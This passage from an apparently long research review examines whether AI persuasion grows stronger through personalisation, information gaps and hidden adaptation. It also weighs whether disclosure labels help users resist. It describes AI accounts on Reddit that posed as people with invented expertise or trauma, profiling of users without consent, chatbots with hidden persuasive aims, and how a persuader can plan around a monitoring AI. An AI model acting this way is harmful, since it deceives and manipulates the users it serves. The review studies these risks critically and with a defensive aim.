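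GPT-4 with the six facts raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%, compared with a human opponent who did not have them. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites this figure as the gain over a persuader without personal data. But it combines the effect of personalisation with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, so the effect of personalisation alone is

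1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.487,

or 48.7% higher odds. The 95% interval runs from −2.9% to 127.6%, so the difference could be chance. The original article called it significant, with a P value of 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, reported a calculation error and changed the value to 0.07. The six facts also made little difference to the measurable features of GPT-4's writing, such as its tone, and they did not detectably help the human debaters.

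Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran seven smaller studies with 1,788 participants. In one, GPT-3 wrote an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet", and extraverts tended to prefer the first. The researchers tested 33 effects across the seven studies, of which 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

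Only the last study compared personalised advertisements with generic ones. The researchers already had personality scores for its 297 participants, and ChatGPT wrote advertisements for each based on their most extreme trait. People who first saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one, on a scale from $0 to $2,000. For a pair of Nike sneakers, the difference was about $5 on a scale up to $150, and it was not significant.

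Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured real but tiny donations. Participants (658 Americans in one study and 642 in another) read six short posts for cancer charities and could split a $0.10 bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and humans wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some suited a very different reader.

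Personalised posts did no better than generic ones in the first study. In the second, they received an average of 13.7% of the bonus and generic posts 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. All six charities competed for one bonus, so the result shows which posts people favoured but not whether personalisation made them more generous overall. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both studies, so better personalisation by the AI can't explain the second study's gain.

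### Political studies that found little

In the largest test, part of the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues personalised conversations in three ways. The simplest gave the model the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it. The other two used that information in fine-tuning or in the reward model, along with nine further details such as age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The information prompt added about five times as much as personalisation.

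The 0.43 points measure only the value of having the information in advance. A model without it could still read what participants wrote and respond to their objections, so even the "non-personalised" conversations involved some adaptation to the person.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 3,681 Americans, one on immigration and one on how schools teach controversial topics. GPT-4 argued against each participant's view with a generic message, a message tailored to their traits and beliefs, or a six-turn conversation. In a fourth version, it interviewed participants to draw out their own reasons for changing their minds. Attitudes generally shifted by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and tailored messages did no better than generic ones. The smallest difference these experiments could reliably detect was about 1.5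 to 2 points, so they would probably have missed a gain as small as the one in the *Levers* experiments.

The tailored and generic messages also made largely the same core arguments, judging by one-sentence summaries of each. Argyle and colleagues wanted this, so that differences in argument quality would not distort the comparison. But it means GPT-4 mostly changed how it presented an argument, so the experiments provide little evidence about what a persuader could gain by choosing a different argument for each person.

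A third study found that personalisation might even make messages less persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested single messages by GPT-4 on four political issues. The average effect was 4.83 points for messages tailored to the reader's real attributes, 6.20 for untailored messages and 3.12 for messages tailored to false attributes. Only the difference between untailored and falsely tailored messages was significant. Using nine attributes instead of one made no detectable difference. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument for a policy may depend little on who reads it, or that GPT-4 may misjudge demographic groups or reduce them to stereotypes.

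### Why the results differ

The size of the studies explains part of the conflict. Suppose that ratings on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 20 points after accounting for people's initial views. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two equal groups, a study needs about (5.6 × 20 ÷ d)² people in total:

- for a difference of 1 point: about 12,500 people
- for a difference of 0.43 points: about 68,000 people

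In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, 300 people argued with GPT-4, which personalised its arguments for half of them. On the same assumptions, a comparison of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 6.5 points or more. Small studies will usually miss a gain of half a point, and those that do find a statistically significant effect will greatly overestimate it.

The measured benefit of targeting also depends on the baseline. Matz and colleagues made many of their comparisons between matched and mismatched messages. In the example with arguments A and B, giving each person the wrong argument has an average effect of 8 points. Perfect targeting would beat that by 3.5 points, more than twice its real gain of 1.5. Likewise, in Hackenburg and Margetts's results, accurate tailoring looks 1.7 points better than false tailoring but 1.4 points worse than no tailoring. Matz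 and colleagues acknowledge that most of their results could reflect the harm of a mismatch instead of the benefit of a match.

Even their generic advertisements for Rome were a fairly weak baseline. ChatGPT wrote five of them from a one-line prompt, and each participant saw one at random, whereas a company would more likely test several and use the best. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) instead compared personality-matched AI advertisements with human-written ones. The AI advertisements did about as well, but this comparison does not show whether the matching helped.

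Some of the positive results concern how persuasive people thought a message was, which is easier to change than their opinions. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the advertisements fitted their degree of openness to experience. In one study by Matz and colleagues, matched messages got better ratings but didn't significantly raise what people would pay. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar gap in experiments on charitable giving, where changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations. The choice of outcome can't explain all the positive results, though, because the gain Caffier and colleagues found was in donations.

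Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the personality studies, argued that Hackenburg and Margetts's null result was to be expected because GPT-4 had received simple demographics instead of rich psychological information. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that GPT-4 had not personalised its messages much and that richer data might help. But they pointed out that party, age and similar attributes strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can actually obtain this information.

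Differences in how specific the personal data was don't explain the results very well. The advertisements for Rome used a single personality trait and showed a gain. The *Levers* experiments used people's own written reasons for their views, which are much more specific, but the gain was under half a point.

The subject of the message may matter more. Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip offers more to personalise than a pair of shoes, since one person wants nightlife and another wants museums. A good argument about pension policy may persuade almost everyone. The nurse's decision about retraining is more like the trip, because regular hours could be decisive for her but irrelevant to a colleague. If so, the results on political issues understate how much personal knowledge strengthens persuasion when an assistant advises people about their own lives. But the assistant could easily get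 some of that knowledge by asking the nurse what she cares about.

### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. The team's AI-run accounts posted more than 1,500 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For the personalised comments, language models first inferred the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their posting history. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) report in *How Far Did They Go?* that the system produced 16 candidate replies to each post and used a language model to choose the winner.

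The users had not consented to the experiment or to the profiling. The accounts posed as real people, and some claimed professional expertise or personal trauma. The team contacted the forum's moderators only after the experiment had ended. Reddit's chief legal officer called the team's actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the preprint describing the results is no longer public.

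Reddit let the moderators release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them. By their count, 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which a language model does not have, and 43% claimed a personal or professional identity. About 93% contained disagreement or correction, and 75% appealed to outside sources. Compared with human arguments on the same forum, the AI comments were more adversarial and relied more on citations than on experience.

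The analysis can't show whether personalisation worked, because the released data do not identify which comments were personalised. Jaidka and Ahmed found "identity targeting" in 46% of comments, but their examples include passing references to teenagers and American tourists, so the 46% figure doesn't measure how many comments used a profile. The accounts did earn "deltas", which users award when a comment changes their view, but generic comments can earn them too.

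### Whether people respond differently

The contest between AI and expert humans provides some indirect evidence about how much targeting could strengthen persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics of the listeners, including demographic, political and psychological ones, changed the size of AI's lead. Only the listener's initial attitude to the policy and prior knowledge of the issue did. AI led by 7.0 points among less knowledgeable listeners and by 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones. If age, party or personality strongly affected how people respond to AI arguments, more of these characteristics would probably have mattered.

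This evidence is indirect because it measures the difference between AI and human persuaders. If younger people were easier for both to persuade, AI's lead would be the same at every age. The AI also had the same information prompt in every conversation, so the contest can't show whether some listeners would have responded better to a story or a moral appeal.

Argyle and colleagues come closer, because they tried several approaches on people with different initial opinions. Some groups were easier to persuade than others, but within each group the approaches generally did about equally well. In one exception, Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored messages were more persuasive for people aged 46 or older than for younger people, although the effect of tailoring did not differ significantly by gender, education, party or religion.

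### Richer profiles and longer contact

Defenders of personalisation can reply that these experiments tested a weak version of it. The persuader had a handful of facts and a single session, whereas an assistant might have two years of conversations. Hackenburg and Margetts say that their findings may be a lower bound, and Argyle and colleagues accept that repeated contact or information that is harder to obtain could make a difference.

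There is some evidence for this reply. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) describes a system that uses people's past posts on r/ChangeMyView to predict whether a comment will change their view. The characteristics that mattered varied from post to post, so a fixed list of demographics would leave out much of what a persuader needs. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of persuasive dialogues, models persuaded better when they had a correct profile of the client, while an inaccurate profile had little effect. The profiles that the best system inferred from the dialogue were on average only 55% similar to the true ones. Systems that infer profiles more accurately could therefore be more persuasive than present ones.

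How large these gains could be depends on how much people's responses differ. The earlier calculation for a reward model with 12 candidate replies also works for a persuader with 12 arguments that are equally good on average, if s is now the standard deviation of an argument's effect from person to person. If the persuader's predictions have a correlation of r with people's real responses, then choosing the argument with the best prediction gains

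r × 1.63 × s.

With s = 2 points, perfect predictions would gain 3.3 points, but predictions with a correlation of r = 0.2 would gain only 0.7. Years of conversation might raise r considerably but would not change s. If s is only half a point, even perfect predictions would gain just 0.8 points. Nobody has measured s well for any subject, so the reply about thin profiles shows that a large gain is possible, but not that it is likely.

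An experiment to settle the matter would begin by testing many arguments on a separate group of people to find the best single one. According to Hackenburg and Margetts, earlier work by Ben Tappin and colleagues found that political targeting based on demographic and political attributes had an advantage, but only on some issues. The new experiment would recruit people willing to share months of their conversations with an assistant, and randomly assign them to four groups:

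- a model that uses the best single argument
- the same model, free to choose its arguments, with the participant's own history
- the same as the second group, but with a stranger's history of similar length
- no persuasion

The difference between the first two groups would be the gain from targeting. Using the stranger's history would show whether accurate knowledge matters, or whether a model merely does better when it can choose its arguments and sound personal. Participants would need several sessions over a few weeks, covering both policies and decisions about their own lives. The researchers should record what people do as well as what they say.

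By the earlier calculation, each group would need about 6,250 people to detect a 1-point difference reliably. The companies that run assistants are in the best position to ask that many people for their private conversations. If using people's own histories added several points, the second premise of the growth argument would have much stronger support than it has now. If it added less than a point even after weeks of contact, the most likely explanation would be that the same arguments work best on nearly everyone.

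## The gap in understanding between assistant and user

Even an assistant that gains little from tailoring its arguments may have an advantage over the person it talks to, because persuasion also depends on what the listener understands. The growth argument's third premise, that users' resistance will not keep pace, is partly a claim about this gap. The gap consists of three asymmetries: what each side knows about the other, what each knows about the subject, and how well each can predict the other's next response. (An assistant "knows" something here if the information can affect its replies.)

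### Three asymmetries

An assistant may have details of the nurse's job, children and worries in its memory, while she may not know what its developer rewarded in training or what it has inferred about her. Asking it would not reliably help, because language models often give convincing but false explanations of their own answers, as Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*.

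The assistant also knows more than she does about most subjects she would ask about, such as developers' salaries. This gap is the most certain to widen as models improve, and nobody would want to close it by making assistants know less. At best, AI developers can make claims easier to check, for example by linking each one to a source. This would matter because listeners in the contest with expert humans could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

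A persuader who can predict an objection can prepare for it. A company can test a message on thousands of people before a user sees it, but the user has no equivalent test. Even people who write a chatbot's instructions are poor at predicting what it will do. In the *Neural Transparency* (2025) user study, participants who wrote such instructions misjudged how strongly 11 of 15 personality traits would show. Better models will probably predict people better, although current simulations of people overstate the effects of messages several times over. Users may not get any better at predicting assistants if the assistants change with every release.

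What an assistant and its user know about each other depends most on how the assistant is designed. Longer memory widens the gap in what they know, but a developer can limit what the assistant stores, publish its instructions and let users see the model it builds of them.

### How an honest persuader moves a rational listener

Clear thinking may not make up for knowing less than the assistant. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a persuader can move even a perfectly rational listener who knows the persuader's method. In the paper's example, a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and will convict if she thinks the chance is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must report the results in full. Although the judge knows that he designed the investigation to get a conviction, and updates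 her beliefs correctly, she convicts 60% of the time.

The same numbers fit the nurse. Suppose that a training company runs the assistant and earns a fee if she enrols on a course. Of every 100 nurses like her, 30 would be happier as developers, and she knows this. She will enrol if she thinks her chance of being one of them is at least 50%. The assistant gives her an aptitude test, tells her how the test works and reports the result honestly. The company's best test would

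- pass all 30 nurses who would be happier as developers
- pass 30 of the other 70
- fail the remaining 40.

Sixty nurses pass, and half of them are suited to the job. A nurse who passes therefore correctly puts her chance of being suited at 50%, and enrols. Only 30 would enrol if the test were perfectly accurate, and none would if there were no test.

The general rule is that a rational listener's beliefs after hearing the result must average out to her belief beforehand. If a pass raises her belief to t, a fail lowers it to 0, and she passes with probability q, then

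q × t + (1 − q) × 0 = 0.3, so q = 0.3 ÷ t.

With t = 0.5, q is 60%. The company can't do better, because if the test passed more people, those who passed would be less than 50% sure.

On average, the test doesn't help the nurse. If all 100 stayed in nursing, 70 would have made the right choice. With the test, the 40 who fail and 30 of the 60 who pass choose correctly, which is also 70.

### What knowing the listener adds

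The company needed to know that the nurse would act at 50%. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) makes the point that persuaders in most real applications may lack such knowledge of the listener's preferences. Suppose that half of the nurses have savings and will enrol at 50%, while the other half have a mortgage to pay and need to be 70% sure. The chance of being suited to the job is still 30% in both groups. The table shows how many would enrol:

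| Test | Nurses who need 50% | Nurses who need 70% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same test for all, aimed at 50% | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Same test for all, aimed at 70% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| A separate test for each group | 60% | 42.9% | 51.4% |

The 42.9% is 0.3 ÷ 0.7, and the 51.4% is the average of 60% and 42.9%. A company that can't tell the groups apart should aim to raise beliefs to 70%. A test with two grades of pass, one for each threshold, would do worse. Because beliefs must average 0.3, the company has a fixed total amount of belief to distribute. Raising someone to 50% uses 0.5 units and wins half an enrolment on average, or 1 enrolment per unit, while raising someone to 70% wins 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 enrolments per unit.

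*Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (2021) describes how the company gets the same result whether it addresses one nurse whose threshold it doesn't know or a crowd with different thresholds. If the company has personal knowledge about the nurse, it no longer has to treat the nurse as part of a crowd.

Only the nurses with savings are worse off. All the suited nurses among them pass either test, so each extra enrolment is a mistake. With the test aimed at 70%, 12.9% of them enrol when they should not, and with their own test 30% do. The share who choose correctly falls from 87% to 70%, the same as if they had never consulted the assistant. They had been getting the more accurate test only because the company could not distinguish them from more cautious nurses.

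The company could ask each nurse how sure she needs to be. *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (2022) analyses a persuader that asks listeners their type and informs each type differently, which can increase the persuader's success. But a nurse who understood the two tests would say she needs 70%, whether or not she does, to get the more accurate one. An assistant that has learned about her savings from months of conversation wouldn't need to ask.

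As with tailored arguments, knowledge of the listeners helps less when they respond more alike, even if that knowledge is perfect. If the cautious nurses needed only 55%, the same test for all would enrol 54.5% and separate tests would enrol 57.3%, a gain of 2.7 percentage points instead of 8.6.

### When users don't know the method

Real users seldom know how an assistant chose what to tell them. If nurses took every pass to mean that they were suited, the company could enrol them all by passing everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives a persuader a larger gain than their model does, but the proof assumes rational listeners. They suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, limited rationality may be the reason.

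However, people are not always worse off when a persuader knows about their errors in reasoning. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) studies listeners who don't update their beliefs correctly. It includes one example in which the listener is better off when the persuader knows about her bias and another in which she is worse off.

### Checking with a second AI

Users can also check what an assistant tells them, which the simple model leaves out. A nurse who passes the company's test is exactly at her threshold for enrolling, so even a little more information could change her decision. Suppose each nurse who passes checks her result with a second AI, which detects half of the false passes and never rejects a true one. Of the 30 unsuited nurses who pass, 15 learn that they are unsuited before they enrol, and total enrolment falls from 60 to 45.

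But the company could plan for this by passing 60 of the 70 unsuited nurses instead of 30. The second AI would expose 30 of them, leaving 30 suited and 30 unsuited nurses, so 60 would enrol, as before. When the company plans ahead, checking reduces enrolment only if it exposes more than four in seven (57%) of the unsuited nurses who were passed. If it exposed 80%, the company's best option would be to pass everyone, and 44 would enrol.

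To plan ahead, the company must know how well users check the assistant's claims. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) considers a persuader that cannot see the listener's other sources and observes only what she does after each round. A company with many users would have plenty of rounds to learn from.

Existing monitors have helped people in experiments, but it is unclear how well they would work elsewhere. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had a separate model watch a chatbot for behaviour such as flattery and favouring one brand. Users followed the chatbot's steered recommendations 71.7% of the time without the monitor and 53.7% of the time when it gave warnings they could dismiss. Each group had only 30 people, and the monitor's output differed from the researchers' script on about a fifth of the chatbot's turns, mostly because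 it raised extra alarms.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, found a larger benefit among 488 people seeking advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Labels that named the chatbot's tactics and incentives reduced the shift in people's beliefs towards that aim by 78%. But the labels came from the chatbot's own plan, which a second AI would not see in practice. When the researchers had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, its agreement with human annotators was close to chance. The two annotators agreed only moderately with each other, so the text may not contain enough evidence to identify the tactics reliably.

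### Leaving for a competitor

Competition might protect users without anyone having to detect manipulation. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor who consults models built by drug companies. Each model wants the patient to recover but also favours its company's drug. If every company has a model, these biases cancel out when the models' aims are averaged, because any prescription satisfies exactly one model's bias. Collina and colleagues prove that when the user's aim is roughly a weighted average of the models' aims, competition can serve her about as well as a perfectly aligned model would.

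*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, a later paper by Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), shows that personalisation can be good for users when providers compete. A single persuader with a private channel to each listener can exploit them one by one, as the training company did. But if several providers compete for each user separately, under a similar condition on their aims, every user does nearly as well as with an aligned model that has the information all the providers share. If each provider must instead treat all users alike, the providers may all end up telling users nothing useful.

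These proofs assume that users know how each assistant will behave and choose the best one for them, but users lack that knowledge. The nurse could compare two assistants on questions with quick answers, but not on whether she should change careers. Competition also can't cancel a bias that every provider shares. If all providers gain from keeping users talking, no weighted average of their aims will remove that bias.

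### Adaptation that users cannot see

*Sensed but Not Told* reports the clearest test of hidden adaptation. In the experiment, 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the model received data on their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. The researchers told participants about this only halfway through the experiment.

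While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it. Across all four conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position 53% of the time with sensing and 26% of the time without it. The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale.

The experiment does not show that the model read anyone's emotions correctly. Turning the sensing off also removed the instructions to infer the user's state and adapt to it, and the chatbot asked fewer questions when sensing was on. It might have persuaded users just as well with a stranger's heart rate, and a larger study could usefully test this.

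After the researchers revealed the sensing, its advantage in the ratings shrank to 0.33 points, too small to distinguish from chance. They always revealed it at the same point, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain the drop. The amount that participants' opinions moved did not detectably change. One participant knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it", so telling people that an assistant adapts may not help them see how it does so.

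### Showing users their profiles

Users are also often unaware of what their own words reveal. ChatGPT lets people read and delete its stored memories, but a model can infer things that those memories don't include. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that made such inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 people and showed them the results. A request for help with a sick-leave email, for example, might suggest that someone feels pressure to work while ill.

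Participants rated 77% of the 215 inferences as accurate and reacted with more curiosity than distress, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. They were less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them (an average of 1.74 out of 5) than with intrusive ones they expected (3.17). One woman said "Oh, my God, it knows" in response to an inference that she might be socially isolated.

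Participants were fairly comfortable with the AI platform using the inferences to improve conversations (3.75 out of 5), but much less comfortable with advertisers (2.58) or outside tools that act on a user's behalf (2.34) having them. This suggests that people would accept a considerable gap in understanding if they trusted the purpose. But the participants were regular ChatGPT users who were familiar with AI. The inferences also came from the researchers' tool, so nobody knows whether ChatGPT had made the same ones.

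Chen and colleagues came closer to showing users what a model had inferred. Their dashboard used the Llama 2 probes described earlier to display the chatbot's estimates of a user's four demographic traits during the conversation. In a study with 19 people, eight were surprised that the user model existed or that it was so accurate. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. But guessing "adult woman with a degree" for everyone would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 participants had degrees, 11 were women and at least 17 were adults under 65.

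People learned more from the dashboard when they used it to change the estimates. One participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, then set his social class to "low", and the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. In the researchers' own tests, a chatbot offered direct flights to Hawaii, but after the same change it claimed there were none. Without the controls, a user who got the second answer would have had no reason to suspect that the chatbot's estimate of her social class had affected it.

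Seeing a chatbot's profile of them could also make users easier to influence. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurate its profile of them was, but a manipulative assistant could also get someone's age exactly right. The dashboard also covered only demographics. To reveal a persuader's advantage over the nurse, it would have to show how sure she needs to be before she acts and what the assistant is trying to get her to do.

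### The comparison with doctors

One objection is that a gap in knowledge can't be dangerous in itself, because people safely rely on doctors, pilots and engineers who know far more than they do. Patients, for example, can't judge most prescriptions. If the objection is right, users don't need to keep up with what assistants know, just as patients don't need to keep up with medicine.

The objection is valid but incomplete, because patients depend on safeguards that assistants may lack. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe several arrangements that make a persuader's reports credible. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals will consider a clinical trial only if researchers registered it before enrolling anyone, which makes it harder to change the design after seeing the results. Contracts and reputation can have similar effects.

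Honest reporting is not enough, however. The training company reported every test result honestly and still enrolled twice as many nurses as it should have. Its power came from designing the test. In medicine, regulators and independent researchers limit that power by helping decide what counts as evidence for a treatment. The equivalent for the nurse would be an aptitude test from a public careers service.

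Doctors' aims are also usually close to their patients', and professional duties, licensing and liability push them closer. When a doctor earns money from a particular treatment, patients have good reason to get a second opinion. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist decides what study to fund in order to influence a politician. If the policy the lobbyist wants depends strongly enough on the facts, the lobbyist does best to fund a study that reveals everything, and otherwise does best to fund none.

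Reputation protects users less when they can't tell whether the advice was good. Patients can't judge much medical advice either, which is why medicine relies on studies of many patients instead of each patient's own judgement. Auditors could study assistants in a similar way. As the researchers did with the flights to Hawaii, they can put the same question to an assistant thousands of times while changing only the information it has about the user, which is impossible with a doctor. But this requires access to the assistant as users meet it, including its memory and hidden instructions, and at present the company that runs the assistant decides who gets that access.

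## Whether disclosure and awareness help users resist

Few users will ever audit an assistant. If knowing about an AI's influence were enough to help people resist it, a short notice above the chat window might be an easy way to protect them. Experiments since 2024 suggest that whether such a notice works depends on its content.

### Three theories of resistance

Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's persuasion knowledge model, published in 1994, holds that people learn over their lives how advertisers, salespeople and politicians try to influence them. Once they recognise an attempt, they interpret the message differently, for example by seeing a shop assistant's compliment as a sales tactic. They may then grow sceptical, look for flaws in the argument or walk away. The model implies that a notice should help only if it reveals an aim that people had not already noticed. *Toward Meaningful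 Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) cites consistent findings from advertising research, where disclosure added little when the persuasive intent was already obvious.

According to Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of psychological reactance, people who feel that someone is threatening their freedom to hold their own opinions want to restore it, so they get angry and argue back. The reaction is stronger when the freedom matters more to the person, according to *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026). The theory predicts that telling people about a chatbot's aim should make them angry, especially on issues they care about.

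Research since the early 1960s has found that people are harder to persuade if they are warned that someone will try. One explanation is that they use the warning to prepare objections. In 1961, William McGuire proposed a related method called inoculation, which exposes people to weakened versions of the arguments they will later face. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a later meta-analysis which found that the protection extended to arguments the treatment had not covered. If that holds for AI, a general warning could help people in conversations on any subject.

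All three theories predict that disclosing an AI's persuasive aim will weaken its influence. They give little reason to expect the same effect from a label that only identifies the source as an AI, unless people assume that an AI is trying to persuade them.

### Labels that identify an AI

Identity disclosure means telling people that an AI wrote a message or that they are talking to one. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some readers were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average.

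Of the readers who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but the label had no detectable effect on their support. Support rose by 0.11 points more among readers who saw the AI label than among those who saw no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). It rose by 1.04 points more with the human label than with the AI label, a difference that could be chance. Older readers, however, reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that factual, logical messages may be credible whoever writes them, in which case a label might matter more for personal stories.

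*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result in conversation. GPT-4o argued against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that the participant held, and introduced itself either as an AI or as an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two introductions. Only 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human, which weakens the test, but leaving out those who had detected the AI did not change the result.

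In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a disclosure label on 1,500 British adults in live chats. GPT-5.6 argued for one of 60 policies, using the information prompt from the *Levers* experiments. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card with the European Commission's badge for AI-generated content, which stayed up for at least ten seconds, and then a banner throughout the chat. Support rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 with it. After adjusting for initial attitudes and the issue, the difference was 0.06 points.

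Nearly everyone in the labelled group remembered the label, but it failed because they already knew what it disclosed. In every group, including the one without a label, 98 to 99% of people knew that they had talked to a chatbot.

An identity label could matter more when people would otherwise think they were talking to a person. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that argued against COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Confidence in the theories fell by about 7 points among people who knew it was a chatbot and 13 among those who thought it was a human, such as a journalist or a communication student. The comparison is weaker because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, although those people's initial beliefs were similar to everyone else's.

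Ballot and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflict with Boissin and colleagues' findings. Health matters more to people personally than most conspiracy theories do, and people may have grown warier of chatbots between the two studies. Either way, the result suggests that the case for identity labels is strongest in situations like the Reddit experiment, where AI accounts posed as people, since a label is redundant in an app that everyone knows is a chatbot.

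### Why people may argue less with an AI

Knowing that a partner is an AI might even lower people's guard. In studies by Tomaino, people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, and they argued back less when they believed their partner was an AI. Pilot studies suggest this is because people see AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many participants said that an AI can't really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed in advance.

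Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek found another possible reason, which Walsh (2025) describes in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* In their experiments, people read a message that opposed their own position on an issue such as vaccination. Those who believed an AI had written it were more open to it, more willing to share it and less hostile to the other side. They thought of AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

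These experiments measured people's openness to a message, which doesn't always lead them to change their minds. But if people do assume that an AI isn't trying to persuade them, they will be wrong whenever a campaign or company has instructed it to do so. Telling them they are talking to an AI would then reassure them when they should be careful.

The evidence that people resist less when they know they are dealing with an AI is mixed. In the earlier debates with GPT-4, Salvi and colleagues found that people who thought their opponent was an AI had 37.4% higher odds of moving towards its view, but they may have guessed it was an AI because its arguments were good. Ballot and colleagues expected people to argue less with an AI and found no sign of it. People also felt the chatbot threatened their freedom more when they knew it was an AI. The topics may explain the difference, since people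 have more reason to defend their belief in a COVID-19 conspiracy theory than their preference for exercising in the morning.

### Disclosing what the AI is trying to do

Intent disclosure means telling people what an AI has been instructed to persuade them of, and how. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group the same label and also told them that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and that it would not admit to persuading them. The card also quoted the chatbot's instructions. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two. The disclosure was estimated to reduce persuasion on all 60 issues.

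The experiment had no group without a persuasive conversation, so these figures are changes from before to after, and some of the change might have happened anyway. If it would have been 2 points, the persuasive effect was

- without disclosure: 12.6 − 2 = 10.6 points
- with intent disclosure: 6.3 − 2 = 4.3 points

The disclosure would then have cut it by 59% instead of 50%.

People's responses fit the persuasion knowledge model better than reactance. Compared with people who saw only the AI label, they scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale of awareness that someone had tried to persuade them, and 0.49 points higher on arguing back. Anger did not rise significantly and stayed low in every group. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group without any disclosure, so they did not resist by ignoring the chatbot. But they answered these questions after giving their final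 opinion, so the answers can't prove that arguing back protected them.

People may not need to know an AI's particular aim to resist its persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short general warning on 3,208 Americans across two experiments. The warning was that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would argue for.

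On average, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% interval 37 to 60%). The general warning alone reduced it by 46%. Also naming the model's side made no detectable difference, though the second study's estimates were too imprecise to rule out a useful gain. Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly. But the reductions were only 1.8 points in the first study and a little over 3 in the second, compared with almost 7 in the British experiment.

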